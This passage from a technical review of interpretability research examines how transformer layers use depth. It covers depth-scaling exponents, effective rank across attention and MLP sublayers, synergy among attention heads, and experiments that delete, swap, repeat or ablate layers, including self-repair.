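Both procedural assembly and ensemble averaging predict small, even rotations. To tell them apart, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the next. On a smooth path, consecutive updates should point in nearly the same direction. The angles were typically large, so neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, which favours ensemble averaging. The researchers did not consider this conclusive, because they had no reference for how large the angles would be in a network known to follow a smooth path.

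### How loss depends on depth

The loss provides separate evidence. Liu and colleagues assumed that the effects of width $m$, depth $\ell$ and number of training tokens $D$ simply add up:

$$L=L_0+a\,m^{-\alpha_m}+b\,\ell^{-\alpha_\ell}+c\,D^{-\alpha_D}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants, and $L_0$ is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. Doubling the number of layers halves the depth term if $\alpha_\ell=1$ and cuts it to an eighth if $\alpha_\ell=3$.

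The data were 203 losses that other researchers had reconstructed from the training runs behind Chinchilla, rather than data from Pythia. The fit gave $\alpha_\ell=1.2\pm0.3$, with $0.98\pm0.08$ for width and $0.30\pm0.01$ for data. Its predictions differed from the observed losses by 0.4% on average. Replacing $\ell$ with $\ell-2$, to leave out the unusual first and last layers, gave $\alpha_\ell=1.1\pm0.2$.

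The depth exponent is hard to estimate because depth and width grew together in these models, with $\ell$ roughly proportional to $m^{0.67}$. A term that falls as $\ell^{-1.2}$ therefore falls as about $m^{-0.8}$, which is hard to distinguish from the fitted width term, $m^{-0.98}$. The uncertainty estimates also disagree. When Liu and colleagues refitted the equation to 200 random resamples of the data, the exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, one-fifteenth of the standard error of the main fit. An exponent of 3 is far from both estimates, but both assume that the effects add as the equation specifies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they proposed the equation based on earlier findings and did not derive it.

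### The teacher-student model

To obtain the missing reference, Liu and colleagues built small networks for which they could control the correct outputs. A "teacher" network of 128 blocks with random weights produces target outputs, and "student" networks of 6 to 48 blocks learn to imitate it. Each block is an MLP with a residual connection and no attention. Since the teacher and students have the same width, any remaining error comes from the students' lack of depth or from incomplete training.

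Some teachers use the same weights in every block, so their state follows a smooth path. Others have independent weights in each block, so their state moves like a random walk, leaving no smooth path to learn.

The expected exponents follow from how errors add up. A student layer that imitates a smooth teacher covers $1/\ell$ of the path in a straight step, which misses the curve by an amount of order $1/\ell^2$. In an ensemble, each layer instead supplies $1/\ell$ of the whole change, with an error of order $1/\ell$. If the errors are independent, the total grows with $\sqrt{\ell}$, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the total error:

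$$\text{smooth path: }\Big(\sqrt{\ell}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell^{2}}\Big)^2=\frac{1}{\ell^{3}}\qquad\qquad\text{ensemble: }\Big(\sqrt{\ell}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell}\Big)^2=\frac{1}{\ell}$$

The experiments matched both predictions. Students of independent-weight teachers had an exponent close to 1 in all conditions, and students of shared-weight teachers approached 3 once training had converged. A block designed to follow curves more accurately raised the shared-weight exponent to about 4 but left the independent-weight exponent at about 1. In the ensemble case, the updates were even across layers, shrank in inverse proportion to depth and were nearly perpendicular to those of neighbouring layers. Language models have the same pattern of updates and an exponent near 1, so Liu and colleagues conclude that most of their layers probably work as an ensemble. This would also help explain why removing a single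 layer often does little harm.

However, the smooth case can also produce an exponent near 1. It did so early in training, and at the end of training when the teacher's output distributions were sharply peaked, because peaked targets made learning much slower. Next-token distributions are often sharply peaked, since many tokens are almost certain given their context. A language model that follows a smooth path but has not fully converged could therefore have an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues set this possibility aside because they wanted to explain the effect of depth after convergence.

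Neighbouring updates were better aligned in students of smooth teachers than in the other students, but the angles between them were still far from zero. Large angles in a language model therefore don't rule out a smooth path.

### Similar sizes and different functions

The rotation angle measures how much a layer changes the state's direction, but not what information the layer adds. Adding either (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) to the state (2, 0, 0) rotates it by about 27 degrees, yet the two updates are perpendicular and could encode unrelated facts. Every layer could therefore rotate the state by the same angle and still perform a different function.

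Weak correlation between neighbours is ambiguous as well. In an ensemble, each update should contain a shared part (the common estimate) and a private part (the error). Suppose the shared part has length 1 and the private parts have length 3 and are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The cosine between any two updates is then 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, which is hard to tell from the 90 degrees between layers with nothing in common. But over 22 layers the shared parts add up to a length of 22 and the private parts to only about 14. Comparing all pairs of layers, or measuring the total movement across them, would therefore be a better test than comparing neighbouring pairs.

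In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared updates across layers in Qwen3-8B. Outer layers tended to reinforce directions already in the stream, while middle-layer updates were more often perpendicular or opposed to them. This is hard to reconcile with one large ensemble across all the middle layers, although a small positive similarity would be easy to miss.

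Zhang and colleagues also found that the content of updates varies with depth. They wrote short sequences that follow a pattern, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", both of which have the form ABBA. They trained a probe to recognise the pattern from a layer's update using one list of words, then tested it on a second list. The probe did best on updates from middle layers, where another probe, trained to identify the visible word, did worse. They call this a double dissociation, but the evidence comes from probes rather than interventions, so it shows only what the updates contain.

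Liu and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their statistics what individual layers do. They also say that no single regime fully explains language models, since the first and last layers seem to perform fixed functions and a few tokens stop changing early. They suggest that layers may form groups that serve different purposes, with averaging inside each group. A deeper model would then have larger groups, which would produce the same loss curve as one large ensemble. In a test on Pythia-12B with a sentence about the Space Needle, one group of layers seemed to retrieve information about the building and a later group to extract "Seattle".

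Every measurement covers a whole layer, which is the main limitation for comparing attention and MLP sublayers. If each attention sublayer fetched a noisy version of the same context and each MLP sublayer transformed it in the same noisy way, the 24 layers would be an ensemble even though the two kinds of sublayer had nothing in common. The toy model cannot distinguish the two either, because it has no attention. Liu and colleagues argue that attention couples positions without changing how loss depends on depth, but they did not test this. Their results concern whether layers resemble one another, so they neither support nor contradict a mechanism that attention and MLP sublayers share.

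### Opposite effects on effective rank

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured the two sublayers separately. For prompts that ask a model to choose among options, he examined how many independent patterns describe the differences between their tokens.

For a prompt of $T$ tokens, let $\tilde H$ be the matrix of residual vectors after a layer, with the average vector subtracted from each row. With $d$ for the length of each vector, the token covariance map is

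$$C=\frac{1}{d}\tilde H\tilde H^{\top}$$

The map has one row and one column per token, and each entry indicates how similarly two tokens differ from the average. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much of the variation lies along each independent pattern. The effective rank turns them into a single number:

$$\operatorname{erank}(C)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

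Two equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 2. If one eigenvalue makes up 90% of the total and the other 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4, because a single pattern accounts for most of the variation.

Across 14 models and 12 benchmarks, the effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the network and then rose again. Eliasof calls this minimum the bottleneck. In Pythia-410M, the curve was nearly flat before training, so the pattern is learned. Effective rank can also show differences that rotation angles miss, since layers with similar angles may narrow the representation at one depth and widen it at another.

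For the sublayer measurement, Eliasof recorded the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP. He used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks (PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge). The 240 examples produced 480 observations. The table shows the average relative change at the bottleneck layer, with 95% confidence intervals. The second quantity compares the covariance between answer options with the covariance between tokens within an option.

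| Quantity | Change from attention | Change from the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | +5.4% (1.3% to 10.6%) | −6.6% (−12.9% to −1.7%) |
| Covariance between options, relative to within options | −4.0% (−7.9% to −0.7%) | +2.5% (0.7% to 4.7%) |

Attention raised the effective rank and the MLP lowered it in all six combinations of model and benchmark. If both sublayers advanced a single process to different degrees, they should have changed the effective rank in the same direction. The result is evidence against that version of shared integration, at least at this layer. The sublayers could still share an objective, because two steps can lower the same loss while having opposite effects on effective rank.

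The signs also need not contradict rank collapse, in which attention makes tokens more alike and MLP layers can slow the process. Effective rank depends on how the differences between tokens spread over directions, not on their size, so halving every difference would bring the tokens closer together but leave the effective rank unchanged. Attention can therefore make tokens more alike while the remaining differences spread over more directions.

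The opposite signs in the sublayer measurement should be interpreted with caution. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its MLP never receives the state after attention, and the split between their effects depends on which output is added first. Qwen runs the two in sequence, however, and gave the same signs. Covariance also gives more weight to tokens with long vectors, so a single very long vector can lower the effective rank. When Eliasof rescaled all token vectors to the same length, an interior minimum appeared in 91% of cases instead of nearly 100%. Repeating the sublayer measurement with rescaled vectors would show whether a few long vectors cause the opposite signs.

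Third, the bottleneck may not be representative of other layers. In Qwen2.5-7B it lies about 11% of the way through the network, while intermediate predictions are most accurate at about 74%. It also may not be the most important layer in its region. Eliasof removed the weaker patterns from the state at different depths and measured the damage to the final relations between options. The most damaging depth was within one layer of the bottleneck in only one of 12 settings.

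### Synergy and redundancy

Another way to measure integration is to test whether components jointly hold information that none of them holds alone. The standard example is XOR, where the target is whether two fair coins landed differently. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict the target, since the other is equally likely to match it or not, but the two together determine it. This information is synergistic because it is available only from the two sources together. If each source were a copy of the target, the information would be redundant, because either would be enough.

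Partial information decomposition makes this precise. It splits the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into redundant, unique and synergistic parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Unq}_1+\mathrm{Unq}_2+\mathrm{Syn},\qquad I(X_i;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Unq}_i$$

$I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. These are three equations with four unknowns, so a further definition is necessary. A common choice is to set the redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. The results in bits for three simple cases are:

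| Case | One source alone | Both sources | Redundancy | Unique, each | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two coins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two copies of the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate coins, with the pair as target | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the third case, the coins are independent and each carries information only about itself, so one would expect one unique bit from each. The formula instead gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, which is a known oddity. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that this definition is standard for variables with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution but may not suit others, where it can still give an upper bound on redundancy. By the equations above, any overestimate of redundancy raises the synergy by the same amount.

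Integrated information decomposition extends the idea to two quantities that change over time. It splits the information that their values at one moment (the sources) provide about their values at the next (the targets) into 16 parts. The two that matter here are persistent redundancy, which is information that is redundant at both moments, and persistent synergy, which is information that is synergistic at both. Two heads show persistent redundancy when they always rise and fall together and their current level predicts the next. They show persistent synergy when each is high or low at random but whether they match never changes. Neither head's level predicts anything alone, but the two levels together predict whether the heads will match at the next step.

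### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied these measures to attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They also studied DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many small MLPs, called experts, replace one large MLP layer, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

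They gave the models ten prompts in each of six categories, from grammar correction to creative writing, and generated 100 tokens per prompt. For each head, they recorded the length of its output vector at every token. They calculated persistent synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads and averaged each head's values over all its pairs. Finally, they ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other.

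Heads in the middle layers had the most synergistic interactions, and heads in early and late layers had more redundant ones. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite followed the same pattern. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core and compare it with a similar arrangement found in earlier work on the human brain. To test whether training produces the pattern, they examined Pythia-1B's training checkpoints. The earliest checkpoints had no synergy peak in the middle layers. The peak emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't create it in that model.

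The measure leaves out a lot of what heads do. For example, a head that writes "Paris" and a head that writes "London" have identical records if their output vectors are equally long. The analysis also tracks changes across generated tokens, not layers, so it doesn't follow information as it builds up through the network. Finally, looking at pairs can miss information that only larger combinations carry. If the target is whether an odd number of three fair coins land heads, no pair of coins carries any information about it.

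The curves show only relative differences. Any ranking puts something at the top, and the study rescales each model's curve to run from 0 to 1, so a slight preference for synergy looks as large as a strong one. The position of the peak is better evidence, because the ranking does not force it to be in the middle of every model.

### Removing synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the core matters to the models' behaviour. They deactivated heads or experts one after another and compared the next-token distributions with those of the intact model. In all four models, deactivating the most synergistic components first changed the distributions more than deactivating components in random order did. In a second test, they added noise to a quarter of the components and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was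 in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same two measures of persistent information, which they call composition and preservation scores, to grade-school maths problems. They ablated heads in Gemma3-12B-IT in three orders. Accuracy fell most when they started with the heads that scored highest for composition relative to preservation, less when the order was random, and least when they started with the heads that scored highest for preservation relative to composition.

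The two studies agree, but neither shows that synergy makes these heads important. Synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while random heads come from all depths. If damage to the middle layers generally harms maths more than damage elsewhere, the ablations would give the same result regardless of the heads' synergy. The random sets should therefore have the same distribution over layers as the selected heads, as in Jiang and Zhang's study of Mamba-2.

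A training experiment suggests that synergy might also matter for learning. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half led to higher accuracy on MATH than training a random half or the most redundant half, over five runs each. With supervised training on worked solutions, accuracy did not differ significantly. The advantage of training synergistic heads therefore depends on the training method. This experiment has the same problem with depth, and it involves only one small model.

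### Heads, experts and ordinary MLP layers

Riedl and Rosas conclude that the core is "a general property of trained transformers", partly because it appears in both attention heads and routed experts. If they are right, this would be some of the most direct evidence that one mechanism is shared across components. But Rosas also co-wrote the original study, so this is not independent confirmation, and the data support a narrower claim.

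The original study measured experts in one model and heads in the others, so it has no values for the synergy between a head and an expert, which would show whether the two types integrate information together. The training control covers only the heads of Pythia-1B, so there is no evidence that the pattern in experts is learned. An expert's record may also partly reflect the router's choices, because an expert contributes nothing at tokens where the router does not select it.

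Even complete data of this kind would show only that two profiles have the same shape, and two different processes could both peak in the middle of a network. A stronger test would remove equally synergistic heads and experts from the same model and check whether performance drops on the same tasks.

Experts are also a special case, because most transformers studied in detail have ordinary MLP layers, in which all neurons are available for every token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues leave these layers to future work, but Zhang and colleagues scored them, using the length of each MLP layer's output in the same way. In Qwen3-8B, the scores shifted gradually with depth, from preservation in the earlier layers towards composition in the later intermediate ones. When they used the length of the combined attention and MLP update instead, the scores peaked more clearly in the middle-to-late layers.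 They conclude that the profile depends on which sublayer one measures.

Ordinary MLP layers share the broad trend away from early preservation but not the sharp peak in the middle, which weakens the claim of generality. The evidence is thin because the scores come from only ten maths questions. Each layer also has one MLP output but many attention heads, so an MLP score describes a much larger unit than a head score, which may explain part of the difference in profile.

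The combined score is also hard to interpret because the length of the combined output depends on the angle between the attention and MLP outputs. If attention writes a vector of length 3 and the MLP writes one of length 4, their sum has length 7 when they point the same way, 5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposed. The combined record can therefore vary from token to token even if neither output changes in length. A peak in its score may reflect how the two outputs line up more than what either does on its own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may miss interactions between attention and MLP components. Detecting these would require pairing a head's record directly with an MLP layer's.

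## Removing, swapping and repeating whole layers

Activation statistics can show that layers make similar-sized changes, but not whether a model's performance depends on each layer. To test this, researchers delete layers, change their order or run them more than once. If all layers performed the same small step, these edits should not harm performance much. But good performance after the edits doesn't establish that the layers perform the same step, because a model whose layers do different things can also perform well after them.

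Take two neighbouring layers that add the updates $F_1$ and $F_2$ to a state $x$. Let $F_k'(x)[v]$ be the change in layer $k$'s update when its input shifts by $v$. If the updates are small, the states that result from the two possible orders differ by about

$$F_2'(x)[F_1(x)]-F_1'(x)[F_2(x)]$$

Swapping two neighbouring layers changes the output very little whenever neither layer's update depends much on what the other writes. For example, one layer could mark a noun as plural and the next could mark the sentence as a question, and swapping them would do no harm. Tolerance to swapping is therefore evidence that layers are independent, not that they do the same work. A stricter test of interchangeability would replace one layer with a copy of its neighbour.

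### Which layers a model can lose

In work first released in 2024, Lad and colleagues tested four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32 layers. They deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model on a million tokens of text.

Deleting one layer or swapping two left 72–95% of the models' first-choice predictions unchanged, but the damage depended on depth. Deleting or moving the first layer left every model with almost no preference among possible next tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In the middle layers, both changes did little harm, and swapping two layers did less than deleting one. This suggests that the middle layers' contributions matter more than their order.

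Agreement on single tokens is a lenient measure. If each token had a 95% chance of staying the same, independently of the others, a 100-token answer would stay unchanged only 0.6% of the time. Many of the changes would be harmless, but one wrong digit can ruin a long calculation.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with probes, lenses and neuron counts, and proposed that models work in four stages:

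| Stage | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletion does severe damage, and heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering (up to about the middle) | Build features such as the sense of a word | A probe for word sense does best near the middle, while logit-lens predictions are still uncertain |
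| Prediction ensembling (second half) | Turn the features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Remove unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and MLP outputs get longer |

The stages support a general account within limited ranges of depth. Neighbouring layers in the middle of the network have similar representations and can be reordered with little harm, as expected if they shared a task. In the third stage, many neurons seem to contribute to the same prediction. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes using a group of token-promoting neurons did better than those using a single one.

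But the stages also limit the account, because layers at different depths do different work. Assembling the pieces of a word, for example, is a separate task from suppressing an unlikely token, not an early version of it. This resembles what Greff and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, where layers refine a representation within a stage and the task changes between stages. The evidence also differs by component, since the first stage depends heavily on attention and the last two are defined by MLP neurons.

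Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the four stages are approximate, that several stages may overlap in one layer, and that individual tokens may follow other paths. The stages therefore summarize average trends. The deletion results alone would not have produced them, because deletion distinguishes only the sensitive layers at either end of the model from the more tolerant layers in the middle.

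### Whether extra depth adds new computation

A layer may affect the model's prediction of the next token without supplying anything that later layers use. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) separates a layer's effect on the prediction from its effect on later layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. It uses maths problems because earlier studies had found that removing layers harms performance most on these.

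They first compared the length of each layer's update with that of the residual vector. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. It fell partly because the residual vector grows with depth, so an update of constant length becomes a smaller fraction of it.

The main experiment was causal. Csordás and colleagues skipped layer $s$ and measured how much the update of each later layer $l$ changed:

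$$\frac{\lVert F_l-\bar F_l\rVert}{\lVert F_l\rVert}$$

Here $F_l$ is the normal update and $\bar F_l$ is the update after the skip. The change is measured as the maximum over all tokens and ten problems, so as not to miss layers that matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates strongly, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The later layers were still about as important for the output as the earlier ones. They seem to adjust the current prediction largely independently of one another.

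Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. With few exceptions near the top of the network, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on later positions. So most of what attention later retrieves from a token is in place by the middle of the model. This fits the guess-then-refine pattern that lenses show, but the evidence comes from skipping layers rather than decoding their outputs.

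*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry in protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. Skipping early layers usually changed later computation more than skipping late ones. But in the models that do not generate sequences from left to right, some early layers also had little effect.

If a model solves a problem in steps, each step needs the result of the one before, so harder problems should make more use of late layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score:

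$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The weight $e_l$ is layer $l$'s effect on later computation, so the score $d$ rises when deeper layers matter more. The test used 20 MATH questions at each difficulty level, and 20 questions for each number of steps from MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain several facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of steps.

Finally, Csordás and colleagues asked whether a deep model contains computations that a shallower one lacks. For every pair of layers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer a third of the way up one model matched a layer a third of the way up the other. They infer that the deeper model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps. Liu and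 colleagues' inverse depth scaling also suggests this.

The linear maps are the weakest part of this argument. Both models start from the same tokens and end with predictions of the same kind of text, so some match at equal relative depth is likely whatever they do in between. A new computation that wrote to only a few directions of the state would also barely raise the average error. The fixed depth may come more from training than from the architecture, because small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the same methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and calls for better-validated measures of depth.

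If the inference is right, it supports a general account of depth in which many layers each do part of one computation. The first and second halves of the model still have different roles, however, because only the first half produces much that later tokens use.

### Running layers more than once

If a layer is a refinement step, a second pass through it should refine the state further. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* tests this in Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B, with all weights frozen. In the simplest version, a block of consecutive layers runs three times before the remaining layers run. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, every choice of block lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy, in some cases almost to chance.

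The study attributes the failure to states that the layers never encountered in training. Its remedy is to average the state after each pass with the states from earlier passes, including the one from the normal run. With one extra pass, the result lies halfway between the normal state and the looped one. The best block in Gemma 2 2B was layers 10–13, and the other models' best blocks also lay between about 40% and 60% of depth. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with equal averaging:

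| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +0.78 | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | +0.59 | +0.34 | −0.09 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | +0.98 | +0.06 | not given |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | +0.56 | +0.25 | −0.55 |

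The average change over the 17 comparisons is +0.19 points. The study gives error margins of 0.4 to 3.6 points for the individual accuracies, and every change in the table is smaller than its baseline's margin. The study also chose the blocks on WinoGrande, so the gains there are probably too high. Without WinoGrande, the average is +0.14. Random noise of the same size usually did slightly worse than looping, which is some evidence that the extra pass adds useful information. But the averaging is designed to keep the state close to normal, so we would expect small effects even if the extra pass were of little use.

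*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) claims gains in a wider test covering seven model families and 45 model–benchmark combinations. Its standard recipe repeats four middle layers with a Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates an update several times and combines the results into a single, more accurate step. Repetition also adds computing time. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) points out that repeating $m$ layers once in an $N$-layer model raises the number of layer passes per token from $N$ to $N+m$. That study, too, notes that naive repetition usually makes the model worse.

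Lad and colleagues repeated layers differently, running each one twice before moving to the next. When they did this to five-layer blocks in the second half of the models, the models became more confident. Repeating layers at about 80–90% of depth also improved some benchmark results. A sharpening stage would produce this effect, although greater confidence does not necessarily mean better prediction.

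Of the three tests, repetition therefore gives the least support to the idea that layers are interchangeable. If each layer performed a generic refinement step, repeating it should work without special treatment. Layers could still be refining the state even though simple repetition fails, because repeated steps can overshoot or move the state outside its usual range. But the failure rules out the simplest version of refinement, in which each layer can take any state and improve it.

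### Self-repair

To measure self-repair, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare how much an ablation changes a word's final logit with how much it changes the component's direct effect (DE) on that logit:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

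In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer with its output on another prompt. In one example, when they disabled the attention sublayer of layer 18, the attention sublayer of layer 20 contributed more. When they ablated middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit on average. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn such backups from dropout, which randomly disables units during training. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for backups to form.

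Rushing and Nanda extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. For some heads, it was close to zero on one token and larger than the head's own contribution on another, where ablating the head improved the prediction.

### Why iterative inference predicts self-repair

Suppose the correct word's logit has to rise by 8, and each of three layers closes half of the remaining gap:

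| Layers present | What they add | Remaining gap | Cost of the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4, 2, 1 | 1 | – |
| Without the first | 4, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Without the second | 4, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Without the third | 4, 2 | 2 | 1 |

The layers contribute 4, 2 and 1 in the intact model, yet removing any one of them lowers the total by only 1. This compensation requires no mechanism for detecting a missing layer, because each layer reduces whatever error remains when it runs. The example also shows how ablation can understate a component's role. It measures the first layer's contribution as 1 instead of 4 and makes all three layers look equally important.

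Rushing and Nanda give further evidence for this reading. In Wang and colleagues' name circuit, backup heads take over when the main name-copying heads are missing. They also copy names in ordinary text, and they start doing so in the test sentences when given the state that the main heads normally read. In GPT-2 Medium, some heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as if the task were already complete.

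They also list evidence against iterative inference. Induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have replacements, and some steps in the name circuit depend on particular heads in a particular order. Iterative inference may therefore describe work that many heads can do, such as copying a name, but not the steps that prepare for it.

### Other causes of self-repair

Normalisation can produce self-repair even if no later component changes its output. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, and removing a head that directly contributes 0.5 lowers it to 14.5. If the removal also shortens the final vector slightly, so that normalisation multiplies everything left by 1.02, the logit rises to 14.79, and the net loss is 0.21 instead of 0.50. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, though they consider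 the figure a rough indication.

Later studies found a smaller share on narrower tasks. One likely reason is that they measured the gap between two answers' logits. Normalisation multiplies whatever it acts on, so it adds less to a gap of 4 than to a logit of 15.

Backup heads are another source. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads from GPT-2 small. This reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Removing eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. To find such backups, they measured how much more each head mattered once the main heads were gone. Ranking heads by this measure put a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also proved that a fully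 dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that anything switches on. They took four instruction-tuned models that judge statements true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Then they varied the signal in these neurons by a factor $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later unit $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

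$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so these units already opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less when it weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. They selected all 81 units for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units.

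A straight line does not distinguish between these explanations. A unit with $E_r(\lambda)=1-\lambda$ contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone, so it would look like a dormant backup. In the three-layer example, the second layer adds half of the gap left by the first, so its effect is also a straight line with a negative slope. The sign of the effect in the intact model does distinguish a counterweight from a refinement step. Many of Ahmad and colleagues' units oppose the correct answer in the intact model, while every layer in the example supports it.

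Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured several of these causes together. They removed name-copying heads from six Pythia models and divided the repair into three parts. The first came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that the model is about to predict and lower it less when that word has less support. The second came from all other components, and the third from normalisation. They also repeated the ablation while holding some heads at their normal output, to prevent repair. All figures are in logits, and a negative loss means the correct name's lead grew:

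| Model | Direct contribution removed | Actual loss | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model repaired all of the damage, and the largest repaired about a third. Most of the difference came from suppression. The two suppression heads in Pythia 410M normally reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in Pythia 12B, so the smaller model could recover more of the lead when that suppression eased. If self-repair came mainly from layers that correct whatever error remains, the larger models, which are also mostly deeper, should repair at least as much. The result is limited to one kind of sentence, but it suggests that much self-repair in small models is a by-product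 of suppression.

In deletion experiments, a model may still perform well without a layer because the layer did little, because neighbouring layers do the same work, or because later components compensated for a large initial disruption. Only the second explanation is evidence that layers are interchangeable.

### Two sublayers in every layer

Deleting, swapping or looping whole layers has the same limitation as measuring activation statistics for whole layers, because each layer combines an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer. If a model tolerates losing a layer, that does not show whether the two sublayers do the same work.

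Some studies also recorded attention and MLP outputs separately and found differences. After swapping layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared each moved sublayer's output with its usual output and with that of the sublayer it had replaced. In the first half of the network, a moved MLP's output was closer to that of the MLP it had replaced, which suggests overlapping work. In the second half, it stayed close to its own usual output and was nearly perpendicular to its neighbour's, which suggests specialisation. Late attention outputs became more alike in GPT-2 XL but nearly perpendicular in Pythia, so the contrast between attention and MLP sublayers depends on the model.

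In Llama 3.1 70B, relative contribution dropped more steeply near the middle for attention sublayers than for MLP sublayers. The two also differed in McGrath and colleagues' self-repair experiments. After an ablation, a later attention sublayer typically added more support for the answer, while late MLP sublayers, which normally lowered the answer's score, lowered it less. For ablations at layer 23, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

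These differences are evidence against a uniform response to damage, but either response could serve the same objective. To test for a double dissociation, researchers would have to disable the two sublayers separately and prevent later components from compensating.

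## Patching attention and MLP outputs while a model assembles words

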